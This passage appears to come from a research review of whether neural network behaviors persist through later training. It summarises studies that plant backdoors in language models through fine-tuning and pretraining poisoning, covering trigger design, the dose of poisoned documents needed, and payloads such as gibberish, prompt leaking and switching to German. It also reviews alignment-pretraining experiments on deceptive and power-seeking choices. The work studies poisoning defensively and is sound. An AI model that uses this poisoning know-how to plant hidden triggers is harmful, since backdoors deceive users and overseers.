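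At a constant learning rate, just 20 triggered examples taught the model the backdoor when they came first in training, but not when they came last. The earlier harmless examples had apparently made the model harder to poison, and the effect was larger in runs of 10,000 examples than in runs of 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Neither view predicts it, because both concern how a model loses a behavior rather than how easily it learns one.

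After 100,000 harmless examples, the backdoor attack's success rate was close to zero, however many triggered examples had come first. The harmless data may have trained the model against the backdoor, though the result could also be the slow loss of a behavior that was no longer being trained. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, it refused 29% of safe requests that sound dangerous, up from 6%. Training that makes a model more inclined to refuse probably has negative overlap with a backdoor that makes it comply, but nobody measured that overlap.

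### Backdoors planted during pretraining

Pretraining gives a behavior much more time to fade. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and placed a fixed number of poisoned documents at random in the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. Every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when there were 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100.

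The largest model trained on about a billion tokens of clean text between poisoned documents, compared with about 48 million for the smallest model in its standard run. If the effect of each document had faded much during these gaps, the largest model should have ended with the weakest backdoor, but the backdoors were about equally strong. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have made up for some fading. However, the researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, so the gaps varied fourfold within each model size, and this had little effect on the backdoors.

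The poisoned documents kept appearing until the end of training, but they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A defender of the reinforcement view could still count them as continued reward. By that standard, almost any behavior that turns up occasionally in the data is reinforced enough to persist, and the view would rarely predict that a behavior will be lost.

In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues directly varied the time of poisoning using Pythia, a public language model whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. They took three copies of the version with 6.9 billion weights, from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step run. They trained each to switch from English to German after a trigger, with the same number of poisoned batches and the same learning rate. After four batches, all three had learned the backdoor well, so the amount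 of earlier clean training did not clearly affect how fast they learned it.

Behaviors learned equally fast don't necessarily persist equally long. The researchers gave the last copy five poisoned batches and then the remaining 995 steps of ordinary pretraining. Attack success fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. In such a decline, attack success falls as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so a step at the end of the run lowers it about a hundredth as much as a step near the beginning.

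The backdoor weakened as training without reward continued, as a defender of the reinforcement view would expect, but it did not disappear suddenly. One possible reason the decline slowed is that clean text first wears away the part of the backdoor that shares weights with ordinary English, leaving a part with less overlap. This explanation fits the model's response to phrases that resembled the trigger. Just after the poisoning, these phrases sometimes caused the switch to German too. Clean training soon corrected that mistake, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

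The researchers also poisoned the copy from step 71,000 in several ways, varying how many poisoned examples each batch contained and how often poisoned batches appeared. They waited until attack success was close to 100% before switching to clean text. The backdoors then faded at different rates. One dropped sooner than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 clean steps.

The time since the last reward can't explain this, because it was the same for both backdoors throughout the comparison. Strength and overlap together could explain it. A backdoor with a large margin and strongly negative overlap would persist at first, then fall below one that started with a smaller margin but eroded more slowly. Souly and colleagues compared only three backdoors this way and drew no conclusion about which poisoning method makes backdoors last longest.

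These tests were short compared with pretraining. The 995 steps are 0.7% of Pythia's run, and the 3,000 steps are about 4% of what remained after step 71,000. The tests don't show what happens to a behavior that a model learns halfway through pretraining if the later data contains no examples of it. Weight decay alone might weaken the behavior over that many steps.

Training that opposed the backdoor weakened it quickly. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, which reduced attack success to almost zero after 250 steps. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 examples of this kind cut attack success to below 30%. The Pythia comparison is rough because the researchers used LoRA and a different learning rate for the opposing data, but it suggests that the content of later training matters more than its length.

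Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) provide a better comparison in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, because they taught different behaviors with the same timing. They pretrained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents placed at random positions. They then trained all the models with SFT and on pairs of better and worse answers, using both helpfulness and safety data.

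| Behavior | Needs a trigger | Measurable after the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Favoring one product or a false fact | No | Yes |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No |

The gibberish backdoor lasted even when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the text.

All four behaviors had the same dose, placement and later training, so timing can't explain why the fourth disappeared. Gradient overlap could explain it, because safety training pairs harmful requests with safe answers and so trains directly against that behavior. Another possibility is that the models never learned the behavior properly. The researchers couldn't measure most of the attacks before the later training, and after it the poisoned models often responded to harmful requests containing the trigger with incoherent text. The poisoning therefore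 still had some effect, but it may never have produced a working backdoor.

### Safety data early, late or throughout

Developers can also use pretraining to teach good behavior. For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens of text. They added safety data from the start, from the 20% mark, from the 60% mark, or not at all. Until the safety data began, the models saw only text the researchers had classed as safe. The safety data included refusals and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger. In one version, the researchers also put a tag in unsafe text.

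When the models generated text in the ordinary way, those that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after they learned to follow instructions. After a further round of fine-tuning on grade-school math, the model that started at 20% did best. But when the researchers used the tags to discard continuations that the model predicted would be unsafe, starting at the beginning worked best.

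An earlier start also meant more safety data. If the data arrived at a constant rate, a model that started at the beginning of training saw 2.5 times as much as one that started 60% of the way through. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing must matter in its own right, because models with more safety data weren't consistently safer. That doesn't quite follow, since the benefit of safety data could rise and then fall as the amount increases. They themselves suggest that early safety data might interfere with learning basic language. Giving every model the same number of safety tokens would separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

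The design also can't test the reinforcement view's main claim. Every model that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so the experiment varied when reinforcement began but not how long ago it had stopped.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They gave some models invented documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. They tested the models on thousands of short scenarios, each offering a choice between a good action and a tempting bad one. When the invented documents made up about 1% of the text throughout training, the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. On questions from sources that the documents didn't cover, it fell from 40% to 6%.

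The effect lasted through SFT and training on pairs of answers. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model that had the same later training but not the documents. The later training included about 150,000 safety examples, so it didn't entirely neglect the behavior. But most of those examples concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the scenarios concerned deception and the pursuit of power. When tested without the prompt, the model with the extra documents did slightly worse after the later training, so that training probably didn't reinforce the behavior much.

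Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in midtraining, or only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens. Before SFT, documents added later had a larger effect. Their concentration could explain this, because they made up half of the text in the final stage and only 1% in midtraining. The amount of data can't, because both models saw the same 500 million tokens of documents.

Later training largely removed the advantage of late teaching. After that training, the model that had seen the documents throughout chose badly 13.2% of the time, and the model that had seen them only in the final stage did so 15.2% of the time. The first model had seen 11 times as many document tokens, but the extra teaching in earlier stages lowered its rate by only 2 percentage points.

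Adding documents about *misaligned* AI systems throughout training raised bad choices from 45% to 51%, but after the later training, this model behaved better than one that had never seen them. Some models that saw such documents only in midtraining, near the end of pretraining, stayed worse. This seems to fit the reinforcement view, which predicts that recent teaching outlasts older teaching. However, time since the last exposure cannot explain the difference between the model that saw the documents throughout and the midtraining-only model, because both saw the midtraining documents. The extra early exposure could have made the behavior less persistent.

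Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. On the overlap view, the early documents may have given the model a clearer internal representation of misalignment, which safety training could then act on. This is speculation, and because there was only one run of each kind, some of the differences could be due to chance. The experiments also didn't include RL.

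The researchers found that the early documents about well-behaved AIs, which protected the models in other ways, did not help prevent emergent misalignment after narrow harmful training.

Neither team trained a model on safety data early and then left that data out for the rest of pretraining. Tice and colleagues could test this by giving a model the same 500 million tokens only in the first tenth of pretraining. Comparing this model with the midtraining model just before SFT would show how training on hundreds of billions of tokens without safety data affects a wanted behavior, provided that both models had learned it equally well at first.

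### Goals taught one after another

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied the effect of order in a much simpler setting. Brown and Young used RL to train small networks to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained many of the networks for a second stage of the same length on a different object, such as a black ring. Afterward, they put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each network went to first.

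Networks kept some of their preference for the first object's color and shape, even when the second object had neither. These preferences had gone unrewarded for 3 million steps. The order of the two stages also mattered when the objects shared a feature.

Brown and Young explain both findings with a model that gives each color and shape a value. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal's total value reaches a target. In a simplified version, every value starts at zero, the target is 4, and a goal's two features share each increase equally.

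| Order of training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then black ring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, the objects have nothing in common, so the second stage does not change the first goal's values. In the other two rows, the second goal already has a value of 2 because it is red, so training adds only half as much. The shape that the network learned first ends up with the higher value, so a network choosing between a green cross and a green ring would pick the one with that shape.

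Order matters in this model even without decay. The network makes a smaller error when it learns the second shape, so that shape gains less. If the values depended only on the most recent goal, all the older preferences would have vanished. A version of the model built on that assumption predicted the networks' choices less accurately.

The order effect was modest, and it explained much less of the networks' choices than which goals they had learned. When Brown and Young fitted a version of their model that included the goals but not their order, it predicted the choices almost as well as the full model. Both stages were always the same length, so the experiment doesn't show how a longer second stage would change the preferences. The researchers also trained only one network for each sequence of goals, and a network with 4.8 million weights in a maze is very different from a language model.

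### Testing a behavior through a reorganization

None of these five studies identified a reorganization and compared a behavior before and after it. Someone who holds the reinforcement view can therefore accept all of their results and still expect a behavior to be lost at the next reorganization.

Grokking would be convenient for testing this, because researchers can see when it happens. They could train small networks on arithmetic and plant a backdoor while the networks were still memorizing the answers. They would then continue training without the triggered examples until the networks switched to a general rule. In a second group, they would keep the triggered examples in the data.

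If networks with different random starting weights switched at different times, the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't at the same training step. All of them would have had the same amount of later training, with the same learning rate and weight decay. The reinforcement view predicts that the neglected backdoors would be gone only from the networks that had switched, and that the backdoors in the second group would survive. If the neglected backdoors faded at the same rate in both kinds of network, the switch would not be the cause.

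The researchers would also need to measure gradient overlap at short intervals, because the switch itself could create negative overlap. If the switch reliably did this to behaviors that had no overlap just before it, the reinforcement view would be right about which behaviors are at risk of being lost and when, even though overlap was the cause.
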